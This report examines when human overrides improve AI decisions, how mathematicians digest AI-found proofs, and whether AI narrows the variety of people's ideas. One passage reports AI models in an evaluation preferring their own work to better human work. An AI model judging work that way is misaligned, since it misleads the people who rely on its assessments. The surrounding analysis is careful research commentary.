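Suppose she settles 80% of disagreements correctly. With the weaker AI, the team is right about 88.3% of the houses, 3 points better than the AI alone. With the stronger one, it is right about 93.2%, almost 5 points worse than the AI alone. She is as good an engineer as before, but her corrections now do more harm than good. She also has less to add, since even perfect decisions would only raise the stronger AI's score from 98% to 99.4%.

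Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps every answer on which both agree, the team beats the AI exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. So the engineer can improve on the AI without being good at settling disagreements in general. She could overrule it only on the three houses whose cellars she has seen flooded.

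In practice, errors are often not independent. If the engineer and the AI both learned from the same faulty map, they will be wrong about the same houses, and she will catch fewer of its mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, calculate how similar two judges' errors can be before combining their answers stops helping. Their simple formula is accurate only for judges who do little better than guessing, so it can't give a reliable limit for an AI that is right 98% of the time. Their results also don't cover conversations in which the partners come up with a new answer.

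### What a weaker judge can still do

Many plans for safe AI rely on people to check its decisions. The engineer's example weakens the case for some of these plans, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI but free to overrule it can easily make its decisions worse. She may also stop paying attention, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, and miss the rare mistakes she was there to catch.

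But accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a barrier costs $1,000 and would prevent $50,000 of damage in a flood, it is worth installing wherever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 50. The engineer is right in 14 of her 308 disagreements with the stronger AI, or about 1 in 22. If she is right just as often when she predicts a flood and the AI doesn't, the town should install barriers where she warns of one, even though most of these warnings will be false alarms.

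Disagreement also helps locate errors. The 308 disputed houses include 14 of the stronger AI's 20 mistakes, so a surveyor who visited only those houses could find 70% of its errors with less than a third of the work. The engineer doesn't have to know who is right, as long as she forms her opinion independently and somebody else can check.

Some oversight is about values rather than accuracy. Whether the town should protect the old market before the new houses depends on what its residents value, and an AI with a perfect flood forecast would still have to ask them.

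### Bad advice accepted, good advice refused

Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In five of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI. In three studies, the doctors' final diagnoses were more accurate than both the AI's and their own first ones, and in all three the doctors had initially been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and when doctors overrode it, they were wrong more often than right.

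Twelve radiologists judging knee scans were right 76% of the time on their own, the AI was right 80% of the time, and together they were right 77% of the time. When the radiologists stuck to their own answer over the AI's, they were right 202 out of 440 times.

Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts fit that explanation poorly, because doctors in the four unsuccessful studies would have done better by trusting the AI more. They gave up a correct initial answer only 9–15% of the time after seeing wrong advice, but kept an incorrect one 59–84% of the time after seeing right advice.

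Other people trust AI too much. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of texts or answered logic questions with an AI's advice and explanations, but could not talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Participants also differed greatly in how readily they deferred to the AI, so some probably needed to be more sceptical and others less.

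Explanations may not solve this problem. In the meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But Campagner and colleagues cite research on how explanations, because they are persuasive, can also make people defer to wrong answers. They suggest that an AI should instead tell the user how reliable it is on the particular case, or offer an alternative to consider.

The order of work could also matter. In all seven medical studies, doctors were asked to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. This is a sensible way to keep people thinking, but someone who has just written down a diagnosis may be inclined to defend it. None of the studies tested the reverse order, so we can't tell from them whether committing first made the doctors stubborn.

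### Teams that beat both partners

Some teams of people and AI do perform better than either alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play a game about ordering stock for a shop. A standard formula recommended how much to order, and in one version of the game a language model reviewed the formula's figure and gave its own recommendation with reasons. On a scale where higher scores mean more profit, people with the model's advice scored 0.534, the model alone 0.482, and people with only the formula 0.466.

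The players helped by noticing things the model missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model didn't always account for this, so players ordered more than it advised. In another game, they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

An average like this can be misleading, because a group can beat the AI even if no individual beats both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose half the players would score 40 alone, the other half 60, and the AI 50. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong ones ignore it, the group averages 55, up from 50 unaided. Baek and colleagues therefore also estimated how many individuals had beaten both, and found that at least 30–60% had, depending on the game. The average gain per person was clear in only one of the three games.

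The experiment is good, but it has an important weakness because the "people alone" had a formula to help them. The researchers also tested a version in which the model placed the orders and players could send it guidance every four rounds. This scored 0.464, no better than the model on its own. The result is discouraging because many companies would like their staff to supervise AI in roughly this way, although better models might use the guidance better.

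Riedl and Weidmann also found synergy in their main analysis, which covered 667 people answering multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Chatting with GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time alone, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time alone, still raised it by about 16 points.

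These people did more than copy the AI, since they improved even on questions it could not answer alone. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, teams did about 5 points better than they would have by following the more accurate partner. A conversation can evidently produce an answer that neither side started with, which is impossible in the engineer's yes/no example.

Skill at answering the questions was only moderately correlated with skill at working with the AI (0.34). People did better with the AI if their messages showed they were thinking about what information it had and what else it needed. This skill might be worth teaching, but the study didn't test whether teaching it helps.

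Riedl and Weidmann use a looser definition of synergy than this report. They count any gain from the joint process, such as choosing well between two answers. GPT-4o with a person did beat GPT-4o alone, so that result also meets the stricter definition. But both models in their study were old by late 2026, and a person could add almost nothing to a model that answers nearly every such question correctly.

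### How chess teams lost their edge

In 1998, a year after losing to the chess computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess shortly before. The computers apparently removed much of his advantage by helping both players avoid simple tactical mistakes.

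"Freestyle" tournaments later let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse method. For years, people who expected humans and AI to work as partners gave this as their main example.

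Teams were still winning freestyle events in 2014, but chess programs kept improving. By the end of the decade, a person who overruled the best program was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The teams' advantage faded gradually as the programs made fewer errors for people to correct, just as the engineer's did when her AI improved from 85% to 98%.

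Chess, however, leaves a human partner unusually little to add, because the program has all the relevant information. An engineer who walked past a drain that morning may know it is blocked when an AI does not. Her advantage could outlast many improvements in the AI's reasoning, at least until the AI can get the same information, for example from a camera.

### Where people still led in late 2026

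People still did better than AI at some research work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded that AI could "not yet" replace the staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

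*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which again none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault if they are used to judge work. But the best average score was now 82%, so if the two rounds are comparable, about half of the remaining gap closed in a month.

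Researchers also seem better than AI at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had confident preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

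With 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by 10 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better science. An AI with better taste than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem. AI agents read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with the papers people in that field published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI's proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The models were fairly good at finding topics researchers went on to study, but worse at coming up with a concrete way to study them. The experts were still guessing which ideas would succeed, but they weren't just rewarding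 ideas for being human.

In medical diagnosis, the evidence points the other way. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a Microsoft AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. They note that the doctors were at a disadvantage because they were generalists and could not use a search engine or consult colleagues, and that the researchers had ties to Microsoft.

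Hospitals normally send their hardest cases to specialists, who might have done better. But the gap is too large for a generalist working alone to overrule such a system lightly. If the generalist's and the AI's errors on these cases were independent, the AI would be right in about 19 of every 20 cases that only one of them got right.

Diagnosis and research proposals may differ because of how soon anyone learns the right answer. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days, so developers have plenty of answers to train on, but it may take years to find out whether a research idea works. If so, people's lead would be safest in work where results are slow or ambiguous, although that is also where it is hardest to prove that they have a lead.

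Some human advantages have already gone. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still listed unfamiliar problems among people's strengths, partly because AI had done badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a newer test, which puts players in environments they have never seen, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that AI is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but that its remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. Anyone working with AI who can't say where it is weak won't know when to overrule it.

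### Counting the overrides

Employers don't have to wait for more experiments to find out whether their own staff add anything. For each case, a hospital would need to record the doctor's first opinion, the AI's answer, the final decision and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. After a few hundred disagreements, it could count how often the doctors' overrides had been right. It would have to repeat the count with every new model, because overrides that helped with one model may do harm with another released a few months later.

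If experienced people who overrode the models were still right more often than wrong as the models improved, the augmentation view would have the evidence it now lacks. If that stopped being true in one profession after another, people might still have good reasons to practise their skills, but getting better results would no longer be one of them.

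## Can people understand what machines discover?

People who can no longer improve on a machine's answers might still learn from them. In mathematics, where AI made its most famous discoveries of 2026, experts have understood some of the new proofs within weeks. But AI produces proofs much faster than anyone can study them, and nobody yet fully understands its proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Knowing, following and using

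The first few odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². A child can know this because a reliable teacher told her, without following the argument well enough to check why it works. A square with *n* tiles on each side has *n*² tiles, and adding 2*n* + 1 tiles along two adjacent sides makes the next square. Since 2*n* + 1 is always the next odd number, each odd number completes a new square.

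She can use the idea if she can apply it to another problem. For instance, she might add layers to a cube and find that they need 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, which add up to 64, or 4³.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. A student can check every line of a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it, and a chess player can use an idea that he can't put into words. Because working memory is small, people can rarely follow a long argument until someone groups its steps into a few larger ideas.

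For many practical purposes, it is enough to know that a result is true. An engineer, for example, can use a formula without having seen the proof. But a person who accepts a result on a machine's authority reasons no better than before. AI's discoveries can help human thinking flourish only if at least some people understand and use them.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive guide that the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 wrote, begins with the zeta function:

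ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler found that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only on the "critical line", the complex numbers whose real part is ½. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, for example, and the formula is off by about 1,700.

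On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the formal proof. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need about 197 days to finish it.

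People could know that the hypothesis is true without reading those lines. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a computer check every file, and neither it nor a second, independently written checker found any errors. People had to read only the short statements of the theorems, to confirm that they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and the list of assumptions, which contained nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

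On the same day, a different mathematician announced an entirely human-written proof of the generalised hypothesis. It is under 1,000 pages long, but according to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it is still under review and people have reported several issues. The 17-million-line proof was therefore much easier to trust, even though it was too long for people to read.

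Knowing the result is already useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold without that condition. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals* contains one such theorem, about sums of powers of primes, but keeps the condition so that readers can compare the theorem with earlier work.

Alpöge himself says he doesn't fully understand the proof, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians check proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

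### Two weeks of digestion

Mathematicians had an outline almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, divides it into three stages, which run roughly as follows:

1. Show that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √*x*, throughout long stretches of large numbers.
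2. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7. The sum would then swing up and down by something like *x*^0.7. When *x* is ten billion, that is ten million, while √*x* is only 100,000, so the swings would eventually break through the ceiling. There can be no such zero.
3. Zeros off the critical line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

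The last two stages use methods that number theorists know well. The difficulty is in the ceiling, which the proof establishes using chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* points out that nobody can carry the idea to the next problem until someone understands why such a long chain works. It uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between establishing that a theorem is true and explaining why.

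People soon began trying to make the proof easier to understand. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which someone reading without sleep could finish in 21 hours. Rubinstein had by then written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in more familiar language but doesn't prove them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the hard arithmetic bound. Other mathematicians have proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to produce a proof that people can read. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

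So far these accounts have explained the easier stages better than the hard one, but two weeks is a very short time. The reduction from 17 million lines to 76,000 also suggests that much of the proof's length had little to do with its ideas.

### Proofs that people have unpacked

Two earlier AI results about the same zeros are further along. In August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the model produced more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It failed to prove the hypothesis but proved that about two-thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of about 42%. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a concise note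 for experts. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) soon reached the same bound by a different method.

In the autumn OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros beyond some fixed distance from the line but doesn't put them all on it. The proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. It combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, although experts had expected such a proof to need new concepts, as Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Two of the number theorists studying the proof had helped to pioneer techniques it used, which must have made it easier for them to understand. The later proof of the full hypothesis uses longer chains of more specialised tools, so it may take longer to understand.

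Other papers soon took the result further. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps OpenAI's main formulas and changes other parts of the argument to confine the zeros more tightly. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) proves a weaker bound by a different method. According to its AI statement, the author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it.

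This is what using a discovery ought to look like, but it's hard to tell from such a paper how much of the understanding is human. The author may have understood the subject well enough to see a new approach, or may have had a loose suggestion that the model turned into mathematics. Publishing a new application of an idea is no longer good evidence that a mathematician understands it, as it was when mathematicians worked without AI.

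### The declarations

A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration says that proofs are valuable both for their certainty and for showing why something is true. It says that the judgement mathematicians develop through their own research is also valuable, because they need it to apply mathematics and to think of new questions. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of this broader understanding, and suggests that the policies of mathematical organisations and research funders might require a human description of the main arguments in proofs that AI produces.

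In September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists went further in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of progress because it required new insight, which other people then studied. If an AI solves the problem but no person gains the insight, the field has not made that progress.

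The medallists also describe how an idea normally spreads. Mathematicians discuss a new proof, give talks about it and simplify it until a textbook can teach it to students. Decades or centuries later, some of these ideas become tools that everyone uses, as Arabic numerals did. The medallists fear that companies will release solutions too fast for mathematicians to do this work, and that the "human transmission chain" will break. They add that supervisors choose problems partly to develop their students' skills, so a student can lose that training if a company solves her problem first.

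People can learn from working on a problem that somebody else has already solved, which weakens the objection about students. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He started with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had settled it two centuries earlier, and wrote down the differences between successive cubes. He made no progress on the theorem, but he found a pattern that later helped him understand polynomials much better than he otherwise would have.

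A doctoral student who spends three years on a problem that an AI solved last week may learn as much as Gowers did, but will find it hard to get a job. The harm comes partly from how universities reward people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, complains that the medallists say too little about this. He argues that mathematicians spent decades rewarding each other for output, and that it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, likewise thinks that mathematicians should put their effort into how they hire, publish and train students, and less into complaining about companies they don't control.

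### What proofs are for

The medallists' main argument is older than modern AI. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He noted that people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem even when they didn't doubt the result, because they wanted to know why it was true.

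Thurston had also seen mathematicians leave a field when he solved its problems quickly. As a young man in the 1970s, he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning out" the subject. He thought people left because he had written up his results in a way that few could learn from and had left others little credit to win, not because the subject was exhausted. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his ways of thinking, and a large community grew up around them.

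The episode supports the medallists' fear, since it shows that a solver who is too fast can drive people out. It also suggests a remedy, because the same solver did much less damage once he took the time to explain. However, one man's account of his own career can't show what AI will do to a whole science.

AI companies are working much faster than Thurston did. Calegari says that OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 6 October, and that some had "tremendous ideas" but were "atrociously written". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same conjecture about computational complexity within hours of each other in late November. If one expert needed a month to digest each of the 700 papers, reading them all would take about 58 years of work. A profession of many thousands could do that once, but perhaps not every few months, and the papers on a narrow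 subject would all fall to the same few specialists. The backlog will grow even faster if fewer people train as mathematicians because they expect no career in the field.

### Gowers and Nguyen

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the medallists' declaration. In his view, mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and seek understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and work on problems to get it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell people like himself that their temperament is wrong.

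This correction is fair, but it makes the situation look worse for people who love being the one to find the answer. They may have lost that permanently, even though anyone who wants understanding can still get it from a machine's proof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

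Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. In his reply, also published by Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the true value of mathematics is understanding, but says that mathematicians have always changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. Geometry gave way to symbols, and later came numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. People also routinely build on theorems they haven't fully understood. He compares losing hard problems to losing the skills navigators once used to find their longitude, which few people mourn now that they have GPS.

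Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything they use. But unlike the Riemann proof as it stood in November, each part of the classification of finite simple groups was written by people who understood it at the time. Understanding divided among a hundred people is still human understanding. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the harder case of a theorem that nobody in the field has read, and asks in what sense the field knows it.

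The longitude comparison applies only to people who needed just an answer, such as the ship's position. The differences Gowers studied as a child helped him because he had worked with them. A device that displayed "true" beside Fermat's Last Theorem would not have helped him in the same way.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede take the opposite position from Nguyen. They argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so what Alpöge released doesn't count. But whether we call it a proof changes very little, because either way the hypothesis is true, other theorems now depend on it, and mathematicians still want an explanation.

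### Whether AI can do the explaining

If AI could explain its proofs as fast as it finds them, the backlog would matter much less, but its record at explaining them is mixed so far. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao complains that AI-written mathematics often fails to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview from which readers can judge whether an argument is worth their time. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares AI's proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*, cites research finding that AI is wordy, dwells on small details and tends to use algebraic procedures rather than geometric insight.

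It's harder to train a model to write good explanations than correct proofs, because a computer can check a proof but nobody has an equally reliable check for an explanation. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that AI will be much better at certifying proofs than at communicating their main ideas, because an explanation has to suit its audience. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably, but adds that an explanation can be too polished. A human lecturer's small mistakes can help listeners, perhaps because watching someone correct a mistake shows them how to avoid it.

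Doğan doubts that AI's progress will stop at proving theorems, and there is reason to take him seriously, because other supposed human advantages did not last long in 2026. But even a perfect explanation leaves the reader with work to do. Research on desirable difficulties suggests that someone who reads a very clear explanation may feel that she understands it but be unable to use it a month later.

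### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. The comparison is hopeful because machines overtook people in board games long enough ago for researchers to have studied what people learned from them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess players ideas that no human had taught the machine. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers worked in four steps:

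1. They looked for patterns in those numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. Each pattern was a candidate "concept".
2. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on examples of it, which showed that it was teachable.
3. They kept it only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players, which suggested that it was new.
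4. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then showed them AlphaZero's preferred play in those positions, and finally tested them on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final test than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. They had received no explanation in words and had to work out from the examples what the positions had in common. The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters can't have remembered the answers.

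The result is promising but small. Each test had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so players may have improved partly because they had got used to the type of puzzle. It doesn't show that they remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them. The participants were also four of the best players in the world, who could see the point of strange moves that most people wouldn't understand.

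### Go after 2016

The evidence from Go covers far more people and comes from real competition. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, professional play changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

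So professionals got better at playing unaided, but what they learned is less clear. Before AlphaGo, teachers told pupils not to invade a corner very early, because the invader gains a little territory while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre. AI programs often make this invasion. A player who copies it may have memorised a sequence, or may have concluded that such walls are worth less than players had thought, which is a principle that applies all over the board.

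Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, found that professionals improved most early in the game. That fits memorisation, because openings repeat and later positions hardly ever do, although players had also been least certain what to do in the early game. However, the essayist Henrik Karlsson reports an estimate, based on Shin and colleagues' data, that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have copied from an AI, and the other 60% from better play where they departed from the AI's choice.

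If that estimate is right, memorising can't be the whole explanation. But it doesn't prove that players learned principles, because a memorised opening may lead to simpler positions that are easier to play well. Researchers could test whether players learned principles by giving professionals positions far from any known opening, where an AI-era principle and the traditional one lead to different moves.

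### Testing for understanding

The same kind of test would work in mathematics. Researchers could choose several theorems that AI proved using ideas that have other uses, and randomly assign graduate students to study an AI's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the field's ordinary methods for the same number of hours. A month later, all the students would work without AI on problems that look quite different from the original theorems but can be solved with their main ideas. Other problems should be included where one of these ideas seems to apply but doesn't, since people who understand a method also know when not to use it.

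If the students who learned from AI did as well as those who learned from experts, and better than those who studied neither explanation, the speed of AI's discoveries would be much less worrying, because AI could also produce the teaching material. If the AI-taught students could repeat the argument but not use it, discoveries would accumulate without being understood unless people explained them. If neither explanation helped with a particular theorem, its proof might contain no idea simple enough for a person to learn. Mathematicians don't yet know whether this is true of the long chains of theta lifts, or whether someone will find a short reason why they work.

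## Does AI widen or narrow what a society thinks?

AI can improve every person's ideas and still leave a group with fewer good ones, because it may give many people the same idea. Suppose a town asks 40 residents how to protect it from floods. If each thinks of a different plan, and each plan has a 5% chance of being excellent, the town has about an 87% chance of getting at least one excellent plan (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Now suppose all 40 consult an AI, which raises each plan's chance to 10% but leads them to only eight different plans. The town's chance falls to about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸), even though each resident's plan is twice as likely to be excellent.

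Researchers use the word "homogenisation" for a fall in the variety of people's ideas. It isn't always bad, since a town is better off if everyone stops believing a false rumour about its dam. Variety matters most when nobody knows the answer yet, or when there is no single right answer, as in fiction. The evidence for homogenisation is fairly strong in experiments on creative work and weaker for science as a whole. The most alarming prediction, that shared knowledge will collapse, comes from an economic model that nobody has tested.

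### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had people write short stories online and gave some of them story ideas from an AI. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were more alike than those written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using AI, but readers get less variety.

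Whether AI narrows people's ideas seems to depend on how it takes part. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's ideas became less varied when the AI made suggestions or led the work, but not when it asked questions.

In most such experiments, researchers assign AI to some participants, but in ordinary life people choose whether to use it, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) tested whether this matters by letting some participants accept or decline AI help. Their work was about as varied as a mix, in the same proportions, of work from people who had to use AI and people who had none. Each condition had only 50 people, but the result suggests that experiments with assigned AI are a reasonable guide to groups whose members choose for themselves.

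### Measuring how alike ideas are

Researchers usually measure similarity with a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction, like an arrow on a map with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and

distance = 1 − cosine.

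For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a cosine distance of 0.2.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used this measure on 68 AI models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each model for original uses for ordinary objects, such as a shoe, and compared the answers of models from different companies. The average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 more varied requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The first drop is large, but some of it could come from models laying out their lists in the same way, because each model's whole list of uses was treated as one text.

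*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a different trend on three measures. Between 2024 and 2026, models became less like one another, while each model's own answers became more alike. So whether different companies' models are converging depends on the measure. But if each model increasingly repeats itself, a society in which most people use the same chatbot will see less variety, even if competing chatbots give quite different answers.

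A similarity score also means little without a baseline. In 2025 a team led by Liwei Jiang argued that AI models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because different answers to the same request often had a cosine similarity above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

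Counting ideas is often a clearer way to measure variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. That is strikingly little variety, but nobody asked 750 people the same question, and many of them might have given the same answer.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories from an online writing forum with stories that ten models wrote from the same prompts. Both human judges and automatic methods found the AI stories more alike than the human ones. Making the models' word choices more random hardly helped, and neither did telling them what to avoid. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, reliably got more varied metaphors by changing the prompt. Perhaps metaphors are easier to vary than plots. Even so, a remedy that depends on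 users writing better prompts would not widen ordinary people's thinking by default.

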